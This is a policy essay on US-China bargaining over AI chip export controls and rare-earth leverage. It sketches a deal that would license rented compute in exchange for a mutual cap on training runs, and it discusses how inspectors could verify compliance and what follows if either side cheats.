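Washington has used chip restrictions to bargain successfully at least once. In late May 2025, it restricted sales of chip-design software to China during a dispute over Chinese exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. It lifted the restriction in early July, after the two governments agreed to resume trade in both the software and the metals. The demand was narrow, and American companies could see whether the metals arrived, so compliance was much easier to check than it would be for a limit on AI development.

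### Talking to China while holding the line

Amodei wants to combine talks with chip restrictions. In a September essay, he proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He also asked Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking tools, stop smuggling, and restrict remote access. In November, he welcomed the new channel for reporting AI incidents to China but did not soften his position on the controls.

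*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down without China, the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" of American companies, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. For this reason, he wants the chip controls even if the talks fail.

But Amodei doesn't offer to relax the controls if China slows down, so his plan is to deny China chips while also holding talks. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise describes the present task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage", a goal that no agreement from Beijing could meet.

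The best argument for combining a slowdown with chip restrictions is that China will agree to slow down only when it can't win by racing. Amodei made a broader version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He hoped democracies could isolate their adversaries until those adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review predicts that people who expect this will be unpleasantly surprised.

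In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. This comes closer to Schelling's idea of coercion because it attaches a demand to the threat. It also implies that Washington would have to give up hope of keeping its whole lead, a concession Amodei does not propose.

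The main argument against combining chip controls with negotiation is that the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". They also quote Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Amodei does not answer this question well, because he doesn't explain what Beijing would gain by accepting his plan's terms.

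Analysts at Fudan University (2026) gave another reason for suspicion. In June 2026, Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The analysts noted that outside observers had linked the call to the filing.

Chinese mistrust goes beyond Anthropic. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, columnist Mark Beall recalled telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Better inspections won't reassure someone who sees arms control as a step towards national defeat.

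Still, Beijing has shown concern about AI's risks despite its suspicion of American motives. In September the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Scott Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of pacing probably reflects its rivalry with Washington and may not be permanent. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he suggests that China could change its position if its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, pressure through chip restrictions would work best alongside shared evidence of danger.

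### The rule before Shenzhen

The remote-access rule that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen summit is a useful test of both arguments. Rhodium Group calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. Scott Bessent's Treasury helped write the rule, and he also represented the United States in the AI dialogue with China, so he was well placed to offer licences under the rule in return for limits on Chinese AI.

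The two governments announced no such exchange in Shenzhen. The timing may owe more to American politics than to a plan to bargain. Jensen Huang, perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI chips to China, had resigned from Nvidia on November 12. According to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), members of Congress were already using the scandal around him to push three bills that would further restrict technology exports.

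The summit went ahead despite the rule, and the leaders discussed AI safety. The two governments had also agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September, less than two weeks after Beijing denounced Amodei's essay. These events are evidence against the claim that controls make talks impossible. But Beijing gave up almost nothing in the agreements, so they don't show that controls make it willing to slow down.

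Beijing may have had other reasons to stay calm. Ryan Hass of Brookings said before the summit that China wanted to "prolong this fragile stability for as long as they can". The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported afterwards in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that analysts expected the new chip curbs to test the truce.

The rule could still become useful in bargaining. Foreign data centres have until February 17, 2027, to get licences for large Chinese customers, so Washington can decide how many to grant and on what terms. It can now offer to restore access to rented chips, whereas before the rule it could only threaten to cut off access.

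### China's counter-pressure

China can also apply pressure, because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and makers of cars, missiles and electronics cannot quickly find substitutes. In April 2025, during a dispute mainly about tariffs, Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, and several carmakers soon had to stop production lines.

The pressure affected American chip policy. In July, Washington reversed its ban on sales of Nvidia's H20, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets. In August the administration also made a deal with Nvidia and AMD. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), Trump asked for 20% of the revenue from their sales of such chips to China and settled for 15%. Washington traded access to chips for metals and money, and got no commitment about AI.

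In late September 2025 Washington introduced the affiliates rule, which extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. Beijing responded with much broader rare-earth controls. On October 30 both sides suspended their new measures, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). The suspensions were originally for one year. Beijing had therefore used rare earths to stop a major American control within weeks.

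China also pressures American companies directly. In September 2025 its competition regulator said Nvidia had broken antitrust law, and in October it opened an investigation of Qualcomm. According to the White House, China agreed in the October truce to end such cases against American chip companies. That autumn, ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reported that China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and that stalled trade talks were costing American farmers billions of dollars in soybean sales.

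| Period | Chinese pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Washington lifted its controls on chip-design software and allowed H20 sales |
| September–December 2025 | Instructions not to buy Nvidia chips | Washington approved the more powerful H200 |
| October 2025 | Broader rare-earth controls and antitrust cases | Washington suspended the affiliates rule; Beijing suspended its new controls |
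| 2026 | Refusal of the H200 | Nvidia stopped trying to ship it; Washington tightened other controls |

The table lists events in order, but only some of them are clearly cause and effect. China seems to have gained the most from its leverage over rare earths. Discouraging purchases of American chips is a different kind of pressure, because it makes a US offer to sell them less valuable. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the H200 decision gave China access to important chips for little in return, and that China didn't even want them.

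Fear of retaliation also stopped Washington from taking some measures. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), in 2025 the administration decided against new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The November 2026 rule shows that this fear has limits. But rare earths remained one of the main disputes before Shenzhen, and threats of more chip restrictions will be less believable if Beijing thinks it can stop American factories in response.

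China's pressure weakens with use, much as American chip controls do, because each stoppage gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. The Cairo Review noted that Western countries would have to rebuild entire supply chains, which would be slow and expensive. For the next few years, though, China and the United States can each seriously harm the other's industry.

### One possible deal

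Washington could use the February deadline to seek a deal with China. Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad in spring 2026. Washington could license them to keep renting 500,000, for six months at a time, if both countries banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The limit would have to apply to both, since China would be very unlikely to accept one that applied only to itself.

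Rented compute is a better offer to China than H200s because Washington can withdraw it and Chinese companies have rented heavily abroad, while Beijing has refused the H200s.

By ChinaTalk's figures, the 500,000 chips would raise the compute available to Chinese companies from about 1.8 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. By Parrack's estimate of how research speed depends on compute, Chinese research would be about 13% faster than if China lost all its rented chips. The licences would give China about a month and a half of extra progress per year, so Washington should grant them only if the limit on training is worth more than that.

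The limit is the weaker half of the deal. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have complied with it, so it would prevent very large training runs without stopping progress. Better algorithms would also let companies train more capable models under the same limit each year. Negotiators could set a lower limit and keep reducing it, but a lower limit would also reduce the number of chips a cheater needed to hide.

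Anton Leicht notes that even American companies have not yet agreed on what should count as pacing. Limits on capabilities would track the danger more closely than limits on compute, but inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

### What inspectors could check

The location of rented chips would be the easiest to check. A trusted server can send a chip a message that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away and can't be in China. The test fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

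Beijing dislikes this sort of technology in chips inside China. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Beijing would probably object less to the technology in rented chips that never enter China.

A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. Data-centre operators can measure power use and the traffic between servers without reading a customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, whereas a group of chips serving customers mostly works independently of other groups. But companies now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results. These attempts look much like ordinary use, and a company could spread them over several sites.

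Inside China, inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and compare the operators' records with the electricity they use. Undeclared sites would be the main problem. About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could complete a training run at twice the limit in six months. That number of chips is about 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of how many have been smuggled into China. They would draw roughly 50 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site could conceal.

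A run at ten times the limit would need about 160,000 H100s for the same six months and about 240 megawatts. Spies and satellites would be more likely to find a run that size, so verification is more likely to catch large violations than small ones. That may be enough if a run slightly over the limit gives a country only a small advantage.

Inspectors could also work inside the companies. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors generally work for the bank's own country. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic might learn its training methods, and an American inspector at Huawei might learn where it gets its memory chips. Using a neutral agency would reduce this problem but not remove it, and neither government would readily open its military laboratories to inspectors.

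*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check such an agreement, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several methods at once would help because a cheat would have to defeat them all. But Baker's team found that developers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. Singer, too, calls the science of verification "nascent". A deal that had to start in February would depend mostly on operators' records, visits and intelligence.

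IFP recommends using the AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes sharing AI research and agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns. Neither proposal requires Washington to relax any chip restrictions first. The two governments could begin with a joint trial at one data centre that both allowed inspectors to enter.

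### If one side cheats

If China secretly ignored the limit for six months while American companies obeyed it and progressed at half speed, the American lead would shrink by up to three months. Mid-2026 estimates put that lead at four to eight months, so the United States would still be ahead by one to five months. It could then stop the rentals, lift its own limit and return to full speed with far more compute. But if AI research had become largely automated during those six months, the loss could be permanent.

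If American companies cheated, China would fall further behind and have fewer chips to help it recover. It would also struggle to detect the cheating. The American evaluators work under agreements that let companies withhold some information, and Beijing has no reason to trust a redacted report. It would need its own access to the companies or an inspection body it helped choose.

Washington could also keep its side of the training limit but end the rentals. Chinese companies would lose 22% of their compute at once, and their research would slow by about 12%. Beijing has good reason to fear this, because Washington keeps changing its chip rules. It banned the H20 and allowed it again within months, approved the H200, and then restricted remote access. The next Congress could also block new licences. The Washington Times noted in May 2026 that some American AI companies lobby hard to keep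 American chips out of Chinese data centres. Those companies might oppose rentals too.

Selling chips outright would make the American promise more believable but leave Washington with less leverage if China cheated. Renting them would shift more of the risk to China. It could protect itself by granting rare-earth licences for the same six months as the rentals, so that each government could stop supplying the other if the deal broke down. Both would renew every six months, so neither would have to trust the other for longer than that.

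Washington would still have to decide which controls it is willing to trade. It could keep the controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, because lifting them would be hard to reverse once Chinese factories had learned to use what they bought, and offer access to rented compute, which it could later withdraw. China would remain short of chips of its own, and Beijing would gain something by agreeing to slow down. This would preserve most of the controls Amodei supports, though he wants Washington to restrict remote access too. It would also reduce the US lead in compute, so it makes sense only if inspectors can detect the large violations that matter most.
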